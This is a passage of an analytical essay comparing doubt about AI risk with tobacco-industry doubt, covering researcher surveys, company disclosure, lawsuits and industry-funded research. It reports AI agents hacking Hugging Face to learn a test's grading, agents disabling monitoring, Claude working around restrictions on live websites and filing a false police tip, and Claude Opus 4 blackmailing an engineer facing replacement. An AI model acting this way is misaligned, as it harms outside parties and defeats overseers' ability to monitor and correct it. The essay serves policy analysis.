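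### Marginal risk and costly commitments

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a different argument, which would hold even if we could estimate the risks. He wrote in 2024 that lawmakers should create new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If fraudsters stole $100 million a year before they had AI and steal $130 million with it, the marginal risk is $30 million. A law that treated AI as the cause of the whole $130 million would mostly target ordinary fraud, which is already illegal.

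Casado has a large financial interest in the outcome. According to *A16z's Martin Casado* (Dotan, 2026), he leads the firm's infrastructure team, which had backed Cursor and OpenRouter, two AI companies that were acquired within four days of each other in August 2026. His argument is still good when the baseline can be measured, as with fraud. It works less well for a danger with no earlier version to compare it with, and it sets no level of marginal risk at which he would accept a new rule.

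Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). Five of them had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The group wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard if policymakers want to address it with "highly committal" policy. This leaves room for less burdensome and more reversible measures on weaker evidence. The group also wanted policy to produce the missing evidence through incident reporting, adversarial testing, monitoring, and research on the marginal risk of each kind of harm. Bommasani's 2025 report for California went further by calling for independently checked disclosure.

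People have appealed to evidence when opposing rules on quite different AI harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks partly because he wanted rules "rooted in science and fact". Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, said there had been no massive evidence of discrimination by AI, and called proposals to deal with it a solution in search of a problem. Investigators can check whether AI is discriminating now, but it is much harder to provide evidence of harms that nobody has yet seen. Casper and colleagues argue that too strict a standard of evidence can itself stop people from gathering that evidence.

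### One incident, two readings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how a test they were taking was graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two communities that drew nearly opposite lessons from the incident. AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment failure that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and no new milestone in hacking. Their disagreement suggests that missing evidence is not the only source of doubt about AI risk.

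Both readings fit the facts, since better precautions would have stopped these agents, and the agents also did something nobody had asked them to do. The security practitioners accused OpenAI of negligence, so they had no obvious reason to protect it. This looks like honest doubt that one more risk finding cannot settle.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking in particular. The first admission weakens the argument in their 2025 essay, which relied on early tests to reveal an unreliable system before it could do much harm. In this case, the harm happened during a test.

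They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise themselves. They call for urgent action on hacking even though they are not yet certain that AI favours attackers over defenders. They have not accepted that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves, and still prefer to identify specific risks and defend against each. They think extra money does more good when spent on controlling agents from outside than on aligning them, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

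Four days earlier, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) had quoted a very different judgment from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support one of their main predictions, that bad behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. They say these agents were incompetent at hiding their traces. But we only hear about agents that get caught, so we would also see a record of clumsy agents if more skilful ones were escaping notice. The prediction may be right, but the incidents are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

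By November the two were working with Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group called STABL and described advanced AI as transformative but held back by how slowly people and institutions change. They want society to become more resilient to AI's failures, with alignment as one defence among many. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research, an assumption behind many forecasts of very rapid progress, and say the tests could give early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

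The incidents also carry some weight by Casado's standard, whatever his own view of them. A human gang could have broken into Hugging Face, but it would have needed a motive and willing participants. Older software did not pose the risk of an attack that nobody ordered, although one case is not enough to show how large that risk is.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys show that the disagreement extends well beyond a few well-known people. AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, has run the same survey, led by Katja Grace, four times. The 2024 round surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought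 that AI safety research deserved higher priority.

The 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and nearly identical questions, gives a better idea of how much answers varied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes three versions of the extinction question, each given to a random group. One asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing either outcome. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

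*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the first version. Those figures imply wide disagreement, since half of the respondents answered 5% or less and the other half must therefore have averaged at least 27%. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

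The answers are not very coherent as probabilities. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general question. Researchers with a firm estimate in mind would not have been so sensitive to the wording, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about calibration.

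Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. Others suspected that worried people were more likely to reply, since only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5%. The worried minority therefore did not produce that median, though they could still have raised the mean.

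How people come to take a survey can greatly affect its results. When researchers asked a similar question at a public Harvard event about AI and extinction, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts avoided much of this problem by writing to everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues.

A more basic limit is that people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. That might explain why some of them are unconcerned, but it is equally possible that people learn the vocabulary of AI safety because they are already worried. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

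Opinion may have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier models. People who disagree about what will happen can also agree about what to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy experts disagreed about nearly everything to do with AI in 2035, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep up with it.

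By 1964, the cohort studies that the Surgeon General's committee reviewed had counted deaths and all found higher death rates among smokers, differing only on how much higher. AI researchers disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction at all, and they have nothing comparable to count. Calling the risk of extinction unproven today is therefore much more defensible than calling the danger of cigarettes unproven was in 1964. But the survey is no reason to call the risk small, since a 5% chance of human extinction would be an extraordinary danger.

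### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress, in testimony on smoking, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Casper and colleagues print this beside recent remarks about AI and ask readers to guess which is which, and it is hard to tell. The doctor's statement is sensible as a general principle, but it was wrong in 1965 because the evidence against smoking already existed.

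Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a standard for judging dissent in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They ask when dissent damages science, whatever its motive, and answer that it does so when four conditions hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates the established standards of its field;
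- it avoids risks to producers, such as needless regulation, at the cost of risks to the public;
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The American Tobacco Company's studies of tobacco workers meet all four conditions. Being wrong would cost many lives, the studies had no record of who smoked, and they protected cigarette sales at the expense of smokers' health. AI is harder to judge. The methods of AI evaluation are still unsettled, so it is often unclear which standards a sceptic might be violating. Whether the last condition is met also depends on the harm, because AI executives are usually not the victims of AI fraud but would die in a human extinction.

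Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no set of criteria can reliably identify bad dissent. Scientists disagree in good faith about what their standards require, and weighing a needless rule against a preventable death is a value judgment. They also fear that campaigns against bad dissent will silence useful critics and reduce public trust in scientists. This is a strong objection to any rule for excluding people from a debate, but some rougher tests can still help a reader who only wants to know how closely to check a claim.

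One test of honest doubt is whether the doubter's private beliefs match the public claims. The tobacco companies fail it badly, because their own scientists accepted in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer, and the companies denied this for decades. But Fisher seems to have believed his argument that a gene could explain the link between smoking and cancer, so he passes, even though the companies were spreading his doubts. Nobody could apply the test to the companies at the time, because the relevant papers stayed secret until the 1990s.

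Outsiders can more easily ask what would change the doubter's mind. The Tobacco Institute fails this test because it did not name a result that would close its "open question". Fisher did better, since his gene hypothesis was definite enough for Cornfield and colleagues to test with algebra. Kapoor and Narayanan do well because they published a list of their mistakes within weeks of learning the details of the incidents. Bommasani's group did less well in 2024. Casper and colleagues call its research milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could say when researchers had reached them. People who fear AI should likewise say what evidence would reassure them.

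Another sign is whether someone holds welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. The tobacco industry did not, since it attacked studies far better than American Tobacco's own. But neither did Fisher, who found fault with surveys of many thousands of people and then built a case on 53 pairs of twins. Most of us look harder for flaws in results we dislike, so a double standard shows bias without showing bad faith. A reader who asks whether an artificial test exaggerated an AI agent's misbehaviour should ask just as carefully whether the test in which agents wrote poor research papers understated their abilities.

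Another test is whether people would still hold a doubt without its funder. The claim that smoking had not been shown to cause lung cancer does poorly on this test, because by 1958 even people inside the industry mostly believed that it did. Doubts about the small relative risks in studies of secondhand smoke do better, since some independent scientists shared them. Each claim therefore has to be tested separately, even when the same company promotes both. Much of the doubt about AI catastrophe would probably remain without company funding, because many academics with no company affiliation put the chance below 10%. Their lack of affiliation does not rule out subtler influence through grants and careers.

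None of these tests shows whether the doubter is right, which an accuser can easily forget. Yampolskiy stretches "AI risk denial" to cover people who accept the science but fail to act on it. By that definition, someone who thinks AI is dangerous but considers a particular law useless could count as a denier, and the law's supporters would not have to answer the objection. Sceptics have used unfair labels too, and Yampolskiy gives a long list of their insults for AI safety researchers, including "fearmongers" and "crazy".

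Research on smoking gained a good deal from its critics. Worries like Korteweg's were a reason to run the cohort studies, and Fisher's gene hypothesis led Cornfield and colleagues to their calculation. They might never have done it if they had dismissed the hypothesis because of Fisher's fee.

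## Do AI companies hide what they know?

The tobacco companies lost in court largely because their internal documents showed that they privately accepted what they were publicly denying at the time. So far, no such contradiction has surfaced over a frontier AI company's models. The nearest example comes from Meta and concerns social media.

The evidence is more mixed for AI. Some companies have restricted what their staff may say or publish, and two states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. But the companies have published a good deal of bad news about their own models.

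### Meta's research on its users

In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in November 2025 from a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. An employee quoted in the filing worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves. The school districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

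Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the districts had picked misleading quotations. The objection to the method has some merit, because people know when they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. The study also tested the effect of leaving Facebook for a week and did not measure harm to teenage girls on Instagram, so its result may contradict what Meta told Congress less directly than the districts suggest. But a company that distrusts a result can run a better study, or publish the flawed one and explain its doubts. The employee's remark shows that at least one person at Meta believed the finding and thought the company was hiding it.

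*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes two leaks from Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. Meta replied that the press had misread the research. It said that on 11 of 12 issues, teenage girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram made things better than worse. The exception was body image. In 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress documents about children using Meta's virtual reality headsets. They said Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. It also told *The Washington Post* that it had approved nearly 180 studies on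 social issues in virtual reality since 2022, some on young people's safety.

The alleged legal advice matters beyond virtual reality because it describes a way to avoid the tobacco companies' problem. If a company never collects the data, it has no private knowledge for its public statements to contradict. A company can have an innocent reason for not collecting data, since US law restricts collecting it from young children, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is following privacy rules or avoiding bad news.

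None of these cases involves an AI model. They show something about how Meta has handled unwelcome research, but very little about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further. They conclude from a handful of leaks that technology companies "routinely detect harm and choose not to disclose their findings", and infer that the leaks represent a much larger volume of suppressed work. That may be true, but leakers tend to choose the worst documents they can find, so a few leaks are a poor guide to what companies routinely do.

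### What staff may say and publish

The best-documented restriction on employees' speech at an AI company was in OpenAI's departure agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which were often most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal became public through Piper's reporting.

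Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

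The agreements covered all criticism, including complaints about pay or management, so they do not show that OpenAI was hiding any particular danger. But they made former employees' silence uninformative. If a hundred safety researchers leave a company and none of them complains, that is normally mildly reassuring, but not if complaining could cost each of them a fortune and they cannot disclose that.

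A month later, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended protection for whistleblowers, as well as legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models. They found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including about safety practices and testing before release.

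Limits on publishing are harder to interpret because companies also use them to keep rivals from using their work. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from conversations with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind now reviewed papers more strictly and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Most of this looks like a company guarding its trade secrets. But one person said DeepMind had also stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rival models, which would be selective sharing. Google DeepMind said its policies preserved researchers' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws.

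In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm. Others told the magazine that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings on how AI might hurt workers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had written to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, should also build solutions to the problems it found. That is a reasonable aim, but it would also give the company a convenient reason to delay a paper on job losses until it had something positive to publish with it.

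Google parted with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after objecting to a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract it. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had offered to resign unless the company met certain conditions. The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the best-known works on the subject. It drew mostly on published research, so Google was objecting to its argument and sources more than hiding a private discovery.

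The DeepMind allegation is the closest parallel to Philip Morris's insistence that a paper leave out the rats. But the allegation rests on unnamed sources, whereas Philip Morris's condition is documented in a letter.

### Bad news that companies publish themselves

In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei said that if AI companies were not open about the dangers, they could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not talk about it. The remark shows that Amodei knows the comparison and wants to avoid that outcome, but it is not evidence that Anthropic is avoiding it. Cigarette makers also promised cooperation, in the Frank Statement of 1954.

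The companies' own publications are better evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model read invented emails revealing that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic must have expected the worldwide coverage that followed. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made ChatGPT too eager to please, and called its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

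OpenAI kept publishing such findings in 2026, even though it was already under state investigation. In early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cigarette maker of the 1960s probably would not have announced a comparable failure in its filters.

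This counts strongly against the idea that the companies conceal danger as a general policy. It is weaker evidence about any particular finding, since a company can publish nine embarrassing results and withhold the tenth. OpenAI could also be frank with researchers while misleading customers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and social media posts that present it as a way to manage one's health, with no mention that it makes mistakes. The chat window has long carried a line telling users to check important information, but a parent who sees the advertisement is unlikely to read the technical report.

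Florida cites the sentence about criminal advice in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as proof that the company has known since at least 2023 that its product was dangerous. This may be legally fair, because warning researchers about a defect does not excuse a company from fixing it or warning buyers. But other companies' lawyers will notice that a candid sentence in a safety document was used as evidence against the company that published it. If publishing risk findings mainly helps plaintiffs, the safest course for a company is to write less down or test less.

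### The break-in at Hugging Face

The two incidents of 2026 show how disclosure works when something goes wrong outside a planned test. The public learned in stages what OpenAI's agents had done.

In July the agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. According to the statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI later published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations.

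Officials wanted more. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded transparency from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced, and California opened a formal investigation. More incidents came out in the following months:

| When | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI |
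| August | How the agents had communicated and joined in the attack | METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models |
| 23 September | Attempts to break into four other targets | News reports |
| Early October | Agents inside OpenAI could disable monitoring | OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California, citing what OpenAI told its investigators |

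One target in the September reports was an Australian government website. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups describe it as a healthcare database in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI companies, and also cite an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library. The groups say that companies were by then investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. Most were presumably minor, but the groups do not say how many were.

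The 21 July announcement is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. The report about disabled monitoring is better evidence, because it disclosed something inside OpenAI that an outsider would have had great difficulty discovering.

The figure of 80 incidents suggests the opposite. OpenAI gave it to state investigators, and California put it in a lawsuit. "Lost control" is California's phrase and may cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that opened a website it should not have. A list of the incidents, with dates and what each agent did, would show how serious they were, but California says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

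In July, OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it could not have concealed it. But it had told the public that it watched its experimental models constantly, and the victim noticed the attack first. California therefore accuses OpenAI of deception about its precautions, which is a different accusation from the one against the cigarette makers. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as California itself points out, so it cannot be accused of denying the danger.

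### Anthropic's report and what METR saw

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

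Anthropic did report incidents that outsiders had largely missed. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it might have stayed unnoticed if Anthropic had not disclosed it. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

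That complaint could describe either poor monitoring or concealment. If Anthropic took two months to notice the tip and then told the police at once, its monitoring was poor. If it noticed in July and waited, it withheld what it knew about a false report from a murder investigation. Outsiders could tell which happened if companies were required to record when they detected an incident as well as when it occurred.

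METR did a more thorough check on 20 October, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

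METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help somebody do it again. But someone who read only the public version would have come away with too high an opinion of the company's monitoring.

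This is the clearest case so far of a gap between what a frontier AI company knew and what it told the public. Unusually, Anthropic gave the withheld examples to METR, an outside group that was free to publish its opinion of them. Philip Morris, by contrast, did not send its unpublished rat studies to the American Cancer Society. But the public would still know nothing about the examples if Anthropic had not chosen to give METR access.

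### What California and Florida allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings". The evidence in the complaint's section on what OpenAI and Altman allegedly knew varies widely in quality.

Some of the material Florida cites in its lawsuit is only background, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and his stock of guns, gold and gas masks. He spoke about both publicly, so they cannot show that he concealed his fears. They also concern the end of the world, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about a chatbot that allegedly encouraged suicide and violence and misled its users.

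The allegations about GPT-4o, released in May 2024, are more serious. According to Florida, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before, and did a safety evaluation in one week that should have taken months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time, and a member of the team responsible later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. If Florida is right, OpenAI knew that it had tested the model less than it should have. That is different from knowing that the model was harmful, but it may be worse in one respect, because longer testing might have shown whether it was.

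Florida also says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but gave the team only 1% to 2%, much of it on old chips. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed at the time that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. This allegation is closer to what the tobacco companies did than most of the complaint, because it describes a public promise that the company privately failed to keep. But the 1% to 2% figure comes from a magazine's interviews, and OpenAI's own computing records would be much better evidence.

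A third group of allegations concerns what Altman told OpenAI's directors. In December 2022 he assured them that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but when they asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. The board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being candid with it, and he returned within days. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Florida replies that nobody wrote a full report of that review. Misleading a board that was supposed to protect the public is serious, but it is not the same as misleading the public.

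In September Florida asked the court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the state now cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Florida therefore argues that OpenAI knew too much about its product's conversations with users and too little about its agents in testing. Both claims can be true, but proving one would not help much to prove the other.

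California's complaint of 16 November is narrower. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models while testing them, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Most of the case for bad faith depends on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If an engineer saw the warnings and somebody decided to carry on, OpenAI knew about a danger to outsiders and told nobody. The company was careless if the warnings sat unread in a log. Researchers often need to remove safeguards to see what a model can do without them, so that allegation is less damning than it sounds, but removing them makes good containment much more important.

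OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The company responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

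The two sides also disagree about cooperation. After California served the subpoena described in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), OpenAI allegedly sent public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies under investigation commonly send as little as they can at first, and some of the details could expose unfixed security holes. Even so, if California's description is accurate, the state had received almost nothing that staff wrote to each other.

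### Without an archive

The lawsuits could reveal those internal messages. If the cases survive the first motions, the states can demand the full list of incidents, the alerts from the weeks before the break-in, the safety reviews of GPT-4o and the drafts of OpenAI's public assurances. They can also question the people who wrote these documents. A draft might show that an engineer deleted the claim of constant oversight because it was untrue and a manager put it back, or that everybody believed it.

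The public may not see any of this. Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies put their papers in a public depository, but a settlement can also keep documents sealed. There may also be less to find than in the tobacco cases, because companies can now leave messages to delete automatically. In 2023, a federal judge in a case about Google's app store ruled that the company had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which were deleted by default after 24 hours. Google said it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence and had handed over a great many documents.

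Until such records come out, the fact that nobody has found a damning memo is weak evidence that none exists. In 1965 nobody outside the tobacco industry could have produced one either. The lack of a memo is probably somewhat stronger evidence in the case of AI companies, because AI researchers often change employers, talk to reporters and resign in public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has also made some private papers public, including the diary of the company's president, Greg Brockman. The passages that Florida quotes are about money. In 2017 Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. These passages don't show what he believed about the risks of AI.

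The same gap in the record should make the companies' accusers cautious, because a few quotations chosen by a plaintiff are weaker evidence than the decades of consistent documents Judge Kessler had in the tobacco case.

AI companies keep one kind of record that cigarette makers never had. Logs usually show the exact time of each step an agent takes, and a monitoring system can record when it raised an alert and when, if ever, someone opened it. Alert records from the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face would be strong evidence of whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

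## Does company money bend research?

A company can influence what other people publish by paying for research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California measured how closely tobacco money was associated with the conclusions of 106 review articles on secondhand smoke, published from 1980 to 1995. A review summarises other people's studies, so authors writing at about the same time had much the same evidence available.

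Authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Of the 75 reviews by other authors, 10 (13%) did. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that a review by industry-affiliated authors was "88 times more likely" to find no harm. The 88 is an odds ratio, like the 14 for Doll and Hill's smokers. The ratio of the percentages is only about seven, because the odds ratio is much larger than that ratio when an outcome is common.

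The figure of 88 is adjusted for each review's quality, peer-review status, disease covered and publication date. Bero gives the results for each factor in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, and only industry affiliation had a detectable effect. The estimate for quality is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality may have mattered too. The interval for industry affiliation is also wide, from 16 to 477, but even 16 is a very strong association.

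The tobacco industry replied that the independent reviews were the biased ones, because journals prefer studies that find an effect and reviewers never see the others. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles on secondhand smoke reported no statistically significant effect. But Bero and a colleague found that such studies took about two years longer to be published, so early independent reviewers could have missed some of them and been somewhat too confident of harm. This delay does not explain why industry-affiliated reviewers, who had the same journals to read, disagreed with the independent reviewers so consistently.

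Bero's funders also had an interest, and they included the American Cancer Society and a California programme for research on tobacco-related disease. Anyone who distrusts the count can repeat it, because the reviews are public. Identifying the authors' ties would take more work, since three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who paid for them.

The count does not show how the association arose. The companies may have changed their authors' minds, or they may have hired people who already thought secondhand smoke was harmless. Ten reviewers with no known industry ties held that view, and a company could have recruited people like them. Rules on research integrity might stop a company from corrupting a scientist, but they would not stop it from hiring scientists who already agree with it.

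### A biased field of honest researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how companies can bias a whole field by choosing which scientists to fund. Its main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, many cardiologists in the late 1970s expected the drugs to save lives, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard warned that the drugs could worsen the heart's rhythm, and judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

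Drug companies funded researchers who tested heart drugs by counting heartbeats. The money helped these researchers publish widely, write textbooks and join government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among researchers without industry funding. After one of the funded researchers, a cardiologist named Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

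Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with the companies, so there is no sign that the money changed his views. Researchers with industry funding also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone.

They then tested the idea in a computer model of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment, where the drug is slightly worse. The researchers want the truth and update their beliefs correctly, but they use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, usually someone productive. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough.

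Suppose each of 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and 4 of them use methods that favor the drug. Those four run 20% of the trials and train about 20% of the newcomers. If a company pays each of them to run 100 more, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, or 37%, and train about 37% of the newcomers. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest funding made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. The company had no influence when all the researchers used the same method, because it had no reason to fund one over another.

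In Holman and Bruner's model, public funding could make the bias worse, because an agency that rewarded the most productive researchers gave much of its money to people whom the company had made productive. The field did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants. Holman and Bruner admit that this policy might be unpopular, and it would disadvantage scientists who had done excellent work with industry money.

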